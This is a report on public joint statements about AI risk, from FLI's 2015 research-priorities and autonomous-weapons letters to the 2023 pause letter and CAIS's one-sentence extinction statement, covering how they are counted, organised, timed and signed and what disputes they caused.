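# Public joint statements on AI risk: how often they appear, what prompts them, and how to estimate the chance of another

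## What counts as a joint statement, and the statements before 2023

Public joint statements on AI risk are texts in which scientists, company executives and other public figures warn together about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), usually with a request to governments, companies or fellow researchers. The present series began in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter on research priorities. The two most famous examples are FLI's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models and a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction, published that May by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. Many of the early signatories were professors, and employees of AI companies have since written their own letters.

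Journalists and politicians cite joint statements as a measure of how worried AI researchers are, and forecasters try to predict when the next one will appear. Both groups need a count of the statements, which depends heavily on the definition used.

### What goes into the count

Here, a joint statement is a public text about risks from AI with several named signatories who do not all speak for one organisation. The letter of January 2015 is a clear example. Its signatories included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google; and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook.

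Corporate pledges and research papers can look similar to joint statements but are not counted here. In a corporate pledge, companies rather than individuals promise to act in certain ways, as seven AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. Governments often negotiate these pledges, so their timing depends on a government's calendar, and they should be counted separately. A research paper can have dozens of authors, but they are responsible for its argument, whereas most signatories of a letter had no part in writing it. The winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine* printed both a letter and a paper: the January letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on page 3, and the three-author research agenda it refers to, on page 105.

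A petition does not count as a joint statement, because anyone can sign it and no selected group heads it. In February 2020, for example, 27 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* about the origin of the COVID-19 virus, and another 20,000 people signed a Change.org petition in support. Only the scientists' letter resembles a joint statement in form. An essay by one person, such as Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000), does not count either, however many people read it.

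A volunteer-edited online list of open letters by academics has rules that could be used to decide what counts as a joint statement. Its editors exclude letters that outsiders cannot sign, unless the letters have both many signatures (at least 10 before 2000, at least 40 after 2010) and substantial media attention. They also exclude petitions, letters about individual academics and demands that a journal retract a study. As written, the rules admit a letter with any number of names if anyone can sign it, and they set no minimum number of signatures for the years between 2000 and 2010. Requiring 40 names would exclude none of the five main statements of 2015 to 2018, which each had at least 70 at launch. It would also give 40 unknown lecturers the same weight as 40 heads of laboratories.

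Two counts come closer to measuring what people want to know. The narrow count includes a joint statement if leading AI scientists or executives are among its launch signatories, the people whose names are on it at publication. A leading scientist has won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), written a standard textbook or presided over a major AI society, whether before or after signing. A leading executive is a founder or top manager of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The broad count includes every joint statement on AI risk that drew wide coverage, meaning reports in several national or international news outlets. Almost every statement in the narrow count is also in the broad one, because famous signatories attract press coverage.

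Both counts cover statements about any risk from AI, including weapons, and include each statement once, on the day of its launch. Neither count includes the statement that a speaker read out at the United Nations in August 2018 on behalf of people who had signed earlier weapons letters.

Launch dates need checking because the Future of Life Institute's catalogue, *FLI Open Letters*, lists some statements months late. It gives 28 October 2015 for the January 2015 letter, 9 February 2016 for a July 2015 letter, and 11 August 2017 for a set of principles from January 2017. These look like the dates of web pages. A forecaster who copied them would get the gaps between statements badly wrong, and base rates (the number of events per unit of time) are calculated from those gaps.

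### How a statement comes about

The organiser of a joint statement is the person or body that drafts the text, recruits the first signatories and publishes the result. Most of this work happens before the statement is public.

Few people draft these statements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and with the heads of several non-governmental organisations. All other signatories learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Signing such a letter therefore means being willing to stand behind it, and often something weaker. FLI wrote in the same document that not all signatories agreed completely with the letter.

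Organisers next recruit signatories in private. The January 2015 letter provides unusual evidence of this step, because *AI Magazine* printed the earliest signatories in the order they had signed, according to its editor. Russell is first, followed by Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. DeepMind's founders are sixth to eighth. Elon Musk, whose name led much of the later news coverage of such letters, is thirty-seventh, behind two doctoral students. The sequence is tidy enough that somebody may have arranged it or approached people in roughly that order. Either way, the organisers put prominent specialists ahead of celebrities.

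The organiser then sends the text to journalists under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour. The press release for the autonomous weapons letter of July 2015, preserved in Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), was embargoed until 6 a.m. in Sydney on 27 July and invited reporters to a press conference in Buenos Aires on the 28th. Embargoes can fail, as in March 2023, when someone shared the pause letter on social media too early and, as the Future of Life Institute admitted, people maliciously added false names before the letter was ready to be published widely.

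At launch the organiser releases the text with the first names, often at an event attended by reporters and experts. A web form then usually opens to everyone, which means many more signatures to verify. The Future of Life Institute now puts every signature through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration by them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes a simpler standard of email confirmation or personal contact for the 2023 extinction statement.

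### Launch names and later totals

The share of specialists among the signatories of the July 2015 weapons letter fell from about half to roughly 13 percent within two days. The launch list had over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 others, according to the release on Robohub. By 29 July, the running total was over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015), a post by Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI.

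By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to an update in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The Campaign lobbies for a treaty against such weapons. The total had barely grown by August 2017, when Conn (2017) reported over 20,000 signatures, just over 3,100 of them from researchers, in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. FLI's counter has since reached 34,378.

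Reports from the launch also disagree. Communications of the ACM (2015), the magazine of the main computing society, reported that more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed. A Campaign to Stop Killer Robots article dated the day of the launch gives more than 3,000, which is hard to reconcile with the Campaign's figure of 3,037 six months later unless someone revised the article.

The launch list is evidence of whom the organiser could persuade in private, before anyone knew how the public would react. The later total reflects publicity, how convenient the form is and how many years it has stayed open. A statement from 2015 has had more than a decade to collect names, so comparing its total with a newer statement's is close to meaningless. The narrow count is therefore based only on launch signatories.

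### The two main organisers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. Volunteers ran it at the time of its first letter, according to a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots article on that letter, and it now reports more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. FLI calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, but its claim to be the oldest is doubtful, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, several of whose researchers signed the 2015 letter, dates from 2000. FLI has worked by bringing experts together and publishing afterwards. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* page describes its conferences as invitation-only and credits one of them with the principles.

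CAIS, directed by Dan Hendrycks, has a shorter record as an organiser. It describes its mission as reducing large-scale risks from AI through research, building up the field and advocacy. It launched its extinction statement on 30 May 2023 with signatures from more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, *New York Times*). CAIS said in a later newsletter that it had meant the statement to establish a consensus that the risk exists, while FLI's letter of that spring demanded a specific step. A statement that makes no specific demand is easier to sign, which matters when comparing lists of signatories.

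People outside these two organisations have also organised joint statements. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, led much of the early work on statements about weapons.

### 2015 to 2018: conferences and the UN calendar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and published the research priorities letter a week later. The conference set the date, rather than an accident or a new AI system. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates the launch to 11 January and reports over 70 signatories. The text, as reproduced in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and avoiding "potential pitfalls".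 It does not call for a ban or a pause, or mention extinction. This mildness helps to explain why LeCun, Musk, DeepMind's founders and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned of catastrophe from AI for years, all signed. On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended, with FLI to hand out the grants.

A team of economists and business leaders followed that June with a letter on AI's effects on the economy, which FLI says was inspired by the Puerto Rico meeting. FLI seems to list the letter twice, under June 2015 and January 2016.

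The autonomous weapons letter of 28 July 2015 made a much more specific demand, a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories feared an arms race and worried that such weapons could provoke a public backlash against AI as a whole. Hassabis of DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were among the signatories at launch.

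Walsh and Russell announced the letter in Buenos Aires at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which was then held every two years. The announcement also fell between two meetings of states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The states had met in April, with Russell among the speakers, and were due to decide in November whether to continue the talks. Communications of the ACM quoted Walsh as telling reporters that he wanted to "help move the UN talks along."

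FLI later claimed a larger role in this letter than it did at first. In July 2015, Tegmark wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page mentions support with hosting, checking signatures and managing the list. In the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), FLI wrote that after Puerto Rico "we produced two open letters". Comparisons of organisers by output should allow for this difference.

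The Asilomar AI Principles came out of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) second conference, held in California in January 2017, and the people who would sign them had an unusually large part in writing them. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first condensed existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the participants. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing rival versions, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list kept the 23 principles with at least 90 percent support, which range from personal privacy to avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. CSER (2017) counted more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January.

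Some signatories still had doubts after this procedure. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, which distracted from nearer problems such as lost jobs. The principles are a borderline case of a warning, because many of them set out good practice. The counts include them because several directly concern risks and Bengio signed them.

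In August 2017 Walsh turned to a narrower group, the founders of AI and robotics companies. He released their letter to the UN at IJCAI in Melbourne, on the day when government experts had been due to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons. The UN had cancelled the meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. The letter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), expresses regret about the cancellation. Walsh kept to the planned date anyway, which shows that a scheduled event can set the timing of a statement even if the event doesn't take place.

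The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, reports 116 founders from 26 countries. Conn counted nearly 100 companies, and FLI's counter shows 110. The release also describes the letter as a call for a ban, but the letter does not use that word. Its signatories asked states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", and Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its publicity. Reports of what signatories demanded need checking against the text they signed.

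Walsh said in the same release that the 2015 letter had helped bring about formal UN talks. In December 2016, 123 states agreed to hold these talks. But Walsh organised the letter, and governments were already discussing the subject three months before it appeared.

The last of the series was a pledge that FLI announced on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm, a month before another UN meeting. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" any work on lethal autonomous weapons, from designing and building them to selling or using them. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations, with separate entries for Google DeepMind and Hassabis. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice from a US defence information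 centre, points out that the same people had earlier asked the UN for rules and were now binding themselves. In the passage that Fortune (2018) quoted, the signatories gave the absence of international law as their reason. The pledge is both a joint statement and a corporate pledge. This report counts it as a joint statement because individuals signed it, and counts the companies' promises separately as corporate pledges.

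| Statement | Launch | Organiser | Names at or near launch | Signatures on FLI's list now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | FLI | over 70 | 11,251 |
| Autonomous weapons letter | 28 July 2015 | Walsh and Russell, with FLI | about 2,000 | 34,378 |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | FLI | over 1,500 by 31 January | 5,720 |
| Founders' letter to the UN | 21 August 2017 | Walsh | 116 | 110 |
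| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge | 18 July 2018 | FLI, with Walsh | 2,400 people, over 160 organisations | 5,218 |

All five meet the narrow rule, and organisers tied each one to a meeting that was already scheduled. But a conference did not always lead to a statement. IJCAI became annual after 2015, and FLI's list has no letter for the 2016 meeting, even though DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players that year.

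### Was 2019 to 2022 really quiet?

The Future of Life Institute lists only three letters from 2019 to 2022. Health professionals signed one on autonomous weapons in March 2019, which now has 276 names. The second, dated June 2020, was about AI regulation. The third, from October 2022, was about nuclear escalation over Ukraine rather than AI.

OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, introduced two important language models in the same period. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, at first withholding the full version for fear of misuse, and described the far larger GPT-3 in May 2020. The regulation letter is close to GPT-3 in time, but FLI's summary of it concerns AI's effects on the economy, society and everyday life and contains no mention of a new model. FLI's page dates are also weak evidence of when the letter appeared.

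FLI's catalogue does not cover everyone's letters, however. In spring 2019, about two dozen AI researchers, including Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, publicly called on Amazon to stop selling facial-recognition software to police forces. Their statement passes both the narrow and the broad test. Other organisers may well have produced more, especially on surveillance and discrimination, so any count for these years is a minimum.

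The gap in statements does seem real for warnings about AI systems becoming more capable in general. FLI's list includes no letter about GPT-2, even though its developer, OpenAI, had called the model risky. One possible reason is that few people outside the field used GPT-2 or GPT-3 directly, whereas anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

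## The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), four months after ChatGPT's public release. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every major developer. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

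The pause would have applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody would have had to withdraw a product or give up AI research. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a model, and only a handful of companies could afford it at that scale. During the six months, these companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent auditors were to check compliance. The letter's requests to governments included new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

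The signatories' worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might one day replace humans. Most of these worries were years old by 2023, but the companies' behaviour was new. The signatories described it as an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They also cited OpenAI's own statement of 24 February, in which the company said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for them. The signatories said that this point had come.

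A question-and-answer page that the Future of Life Institute published days after the letter cites precedents from biology, including the 1975 Asilomar conference. That conference drew up rules for research on recombinant DNA after scientists had halted some of their experiments. The comparison is a little flattering, because the biologists had stopped their own work, whereas few signatories of the pause letter had any part in the training it would have stopped.

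### The product race and the release of GPT-4

ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google. *Wired*'s *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Google had developed some of the underlying technology but had held back its own language models over ethical concerns. In December, Google's management declared a "code red", shifting the company's focus to AI and reviewing new products faster. In February, Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI, launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's signatories, quotes the announcement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "a race starts today". OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the week after that.

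The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that it had come out the day before.

| Date | Event | Days before the letter became public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 119 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | 50 |
| 24 February 2023 | OpenAI publishes the statement quoted in the letter | 33 |
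| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 15 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date printed on the letter | 7 |
| 29 March 2023 | The letter becomes public | 0 |

If the release of GPT-4 caused the letter, FLI had 15 days to draft a text, consult experts and recruit its first signatories. It probably started earlier. Struckman and Kupiec write that FLI had signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry "weeks before" publication. Even if that means only two weeks before 29 March, FLI had the signatures by 15 March, one day after the release, which is too soon to have collected hundreds. Struckman and Kupiec give the publication date as 22 March, which would move the two-week mark back to 8 March, before GPT-4 was released.

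This evidence is thin, though. Struckman and Kupiec do not say how they know when FLI recruited people, and "weeks" could loosely mean ten days. Their questionnaire asked signatories when they had first heard of the letter. The answers could settle the question, but Struckman and Kupiec do not report them.

FLI finished the letter after GPT-4's release. The letter's notes cite OpenAI's technical report, which came out with the model, and a study of the model by Microsoft researchers dated 22 March, the same day as the letter. But FLI could have added these notes at the last minute and written the rest before the release. The mention of GPT-4 in the letter's demand doesn't show when FLI wrote it, because the industry had been expecting a model of that name for months.

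Some people did sign because of GPT-4. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Wired* that researchers and the public had barely had time to explore ChatGPT before OpenAI upgraded it. Six months later, in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark named GPT-4 as the system that had proved experts' forecasts too slow. GPT-4's release date doesn't mark when specialists could first try it. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so a version had been available to them since February.

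Most likely, the product race prompted FLI to act in February or early March, and GPT-4 then gave the letter the threshold for its proposed pause and a much larger audience. The embargoed text leaked, so FLI may not have planned to publish on 29 March.

### Why people signed

Many early signatories disagreed with much of what they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

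Struckman and Kupiec did the study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that spring. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, who lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

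Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some would still have welcomed it, including Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, who thought it wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". Most did not share the fear of an AI apocalypse expressed in parts of the letter, but James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

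Several participants hoped to help the developers. Phillip Isola of MIT blamed competition rather than bad intentions, and Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Perilli disagreed. He thought a group of researchers would not stop people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks.

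Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Nearly everyone also hoped to change how the public understood AI. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would have been happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates saw that the main signatories gave the letter a good chance of publicity. This suggests that famous early signatories help an organiser recruit people who dislike the text.

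All the participants thought companies were moving too fast, and none wanted to leave AI entirely to the market. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand described signing as weighing up a document and finding that, on average, it matched his beliefs.

The study has serious limits, several of which Struckman and Kupiec admit. It is a course paper without peer review. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and those who did may have cared more about the letter than the rest. MIT, where Tegmark teaches, is overrepresented. Because the study includes only signatories, it cannot show how they differed from people who refused. Struckman and Kupiec also describe their findings on motives in phrases such as "almost none" rather than numbers.

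The timing of the interviews also makes them less reliable. Most took place between 20 April and 8 May, when it was already fairly clear that no company would pause, and interviewees could save face by saying they had never expected one. The same doubt applies to later statements by the letter's best-known supporters. Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk said in June that he had wanted to put his view on record and "didn’t think anyone would actually agree" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). The Future of Life Institute was somewhat more hopeful at the time. Its question-and-answer page described its central hope as a pause in which the racing companies would coordinate on safety, though it also expected the letter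 to help build political will.

These accounts still agree enough to affect how one should read the list of signatories. A signature on the pause letter was good evidence that someone wanted more attention to AI and more regulation of it, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the pause.

### False names and changing totals

Fake names appeared on FLI's list of signatories almost immediately. Commenters in *FLI open letter*, a 2023 thread on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the web form was publishing names without checking them. LeCun, who had signed FLI's first letter in 2015, was listed briefly but denied having signed. One commenter, who had helped to run an earlier petition, said that its organisers had read every name before publishing it. He estimated that checking emails would delay prominent signatories by between 6 and 48 hours, a short wait for a list that people could trust.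 FLI tightened its procedure and said that the names at the top were genuine, but the fakes had already drawn attention.

Some of the names removed from the letter were false, but Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University did sign. He asked FLI to remove his name a day later, as scientists argued about what to demand.

The list grew quickly. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures early on 29 March, and Fortune reported more than 1,300 the next day. The total had passed 1,800 by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. On its question-and-answer page, also dated 31 March, FLI claims that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Either FLI updated the page later or it was counting names it had not yet published.

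Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but FLI's counter showed 31,810 in August 2026. The larger figure probably includes many signatures that FLI could not verify. Under either total, the letter belongs in the narrow count because Bengio and Russell both signed at launch.

### Who did not sign

The people whose companies would have had to stop training did not sign. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. A commenter in *FLI open letter* pointed out that Hassabis had earlier said DeepMind might have a responsibility to pause at some point.

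Pichai called the pause "sort of a collective action problem", in which every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but one that stopped alone would fall behind. FLI saw the problem in almost the same way. It believed that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure. The disagreement was about whether a letter could bring about such a commitment. Mollman reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the *Financial Times* that the proposal was "not plausibly implementable".

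Some people who feared AI did not sign the letter. Hinton, who had signed the 2015 weapons letter and left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, rejected the pause because he thought the research would simply happen in China. The Future of Life Institute answered this objection by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. Yudkowsky, another signatory from 2015, wrote in *Time* on the day the letter came out that a six-month pause was too little.

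Several commenters on LessWrong, where many people take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, also declined to sign:

- One argued that OpenAI had a clear lead, so a pause would in practice stop only OpenAI and let its competitors catch up. A close race between several companies could be more dangerous than one company with time to slow down.
- Another thought that companies barred from training larger models would put more effort into making small ones cleverer. He considered that kind of research the more dangerous route to AGI.
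- A third did not believe that anyone could write rules guaranteeing safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" within six months, and did not want to have promised it. Someone replied that the letter asked for *at least* six months, which he accepted, but he still declined because he distrusted the appeal to governments.

The first argument depends on how close OpenAI's competitors were, and the commenters disagreed about this. One pointed out that companies often say nothing about a model until it is ready.

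FLI was not sure of the facts either. An early version of the letter said GPT-5 was already in training, but OpenAI told *Wired* that it was not. FLI removed the phrase, which *In Sudden Alarm* describes as an error in an earlier draft. If OpenAI's statement was accurate, the company with the most to lose from a pause had not yet started the training that the signatories wanted it to stop.

Some company heads did sign, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller laboratory. So did a handful of people who listed Google or Microsoft as their employer. Critics suspected that businesses with no rival to GPT-4 were trying to slow OpenAI down. They particularly suspected Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and whose foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that the accusation was "hilarious" and that Musk had played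 no part in drafting the letter. Commercial rivalry may explain a few signatures, but not those of Bengio, Russell or the other academics, who had no competing product to sell.

Two months later, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, along with other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

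### The dispute over present harms

FLI's first footnote cited 12 works as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and several of the cited authors objected. The best-known of the 12 was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), whose authors included Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It was about the damage that unintelligent systems can do, and warned that large language models string words together without understanding them, pick up prejudices from their training data and use a great deal of energy.

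Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She added that it was unclear which systems would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru also criticised the letter on Twitter, and Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited authors, objected for a slightly different reason. She argues in her research that today's AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions, long before it reaches human-level intelligence. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk signed a warning about untruth when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it. Dan Hendrycks, whose work FLI had also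 cited, stood by the letter.

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing a paper implied only that its authors endorsed the sentence with the footnote. This defence is weak, because that sentence concerns systems with human-competitive intelligence and "Stochastic Parrots" discusses models that lack it.

The Future of Life Institute gave a better answer on its question-and-answer page. It listed discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage among the harms it cared about, and named laws and standards it had supported to counter them, including the European Union's AI Act. It answered Mitchell's question about the threshold by saying that most researchers considered the amount of computation used in training a good measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply to all training above a fixed amount.

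The critics still had a point that the letter's main demand would not have addressed present harms, since a ban on training larger models would have left GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bing as they were. Some of its other proposals, such as liability and watermarking, would have helped with those harms, but few people remember the letter for them.

Many signatories had the same concerns as the critics. Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that "doomsday is not upon us" and that the immediate danger came first. Winfield was angry about low-paid workers in poorer countries who screen disturbing material for technology companies. Others worried about fraud, chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, and the concentration of power in a few firms, and most mentioned job losses. The dispute was therefore partly about whether to join a coalition led by FLI. Winfield and Vardi accepted its framing in return for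 publicity, while Mitchell, Gebru and Bender thought the framing itself was harmful.

### Attention without a pause

No company paused. Six months later, Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. It wrote that AI development had sped up, with OpenAI releasing more capable models and Meta and Amazon moving resources into AI.

The letter received far more publicity than any of FLI's earlier letters on AI. The BBC led its six o'clock radio news with the story, and the main American networks covered it. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington non-profit, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. AAAI published its own open letter soon afterwards.

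Tegmark considered the letter a success because it had made the dangers of AI a mainstream subject, as he said in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. He also told Albergotti that US Senate hearings had followed, and that a recent poll had found two-thirds of Americans in favour of some kind of pause.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Millions of people had tried ChatGPT by then, and politicians would probably have held hearings about it anyway. The European Union was working on its AI law before the product race began. The head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had signed the letter, but his organisation was already planning its complaint when the letter came out. The letter's clearest contribution was to give journalists and politicians a list of respected scientists they could cite.

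Albergotti also asked Tegmark that September whether the world needed another letter soon. Tegmark said the ideas were already there and that politicians now had to act. FLI's catalogue dates its next open letter on AI, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, to 25 October, less than five weeks later.

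## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a signed statement of 22 words. Its signatories wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", and compared that risk with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came with a preamble more than twice as long. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not describe the risks, estimate how severe they were, or suggest how to reduce them and who should do it.

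CAIS left all this out on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He told Meyer that a longer text gives people small details to object to. He was looking for experts who agreed that the danger was serious, even if they disagreed about what form it would take or what to do about it. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had come up with the idea of a single sentence for the same reason.

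People who sign even a one-sentence statement may not fully agree with it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed this one and then partly retracted his support on his blog. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, Schneier explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

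### Who signed this time

Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". CAIS's sentence also lacked technical nuance, but it did not call for a pause, and Altman signed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, signed it too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), in a copy archived the day after launch, lists more than 50 people who worked for these three companies.

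The table compares some of the best-known names on the two lists.

| Group | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | none | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Senior executives at Microsoft and Google | none | Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), James Manyika (Google) |
| Heads of smaller AI companies | Emad Mostaque, Connor Leahy | Mostaque, Leahy, Mustafa Suleyman |
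| Turing Award winners | Yoshua Bengio | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Martin Hellman |
| Authors of the standard AI textbook | Stuart Russell | Russell, Peter Norvig |
| Meta's leaders and Yann LeCun | none | none |
| Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak | both | neither |

The academic signatories changed less between the pause letter and CAIS's statement than the executives did. Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and Phillip Isola signed both. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to how the pause letter cited her research, signed CAIS's statement, which doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction.

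CAIS also recruited signatories from well beyond computer science. They included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too. A week after the launch, CAIS reported signatories from more than two dozen countries.

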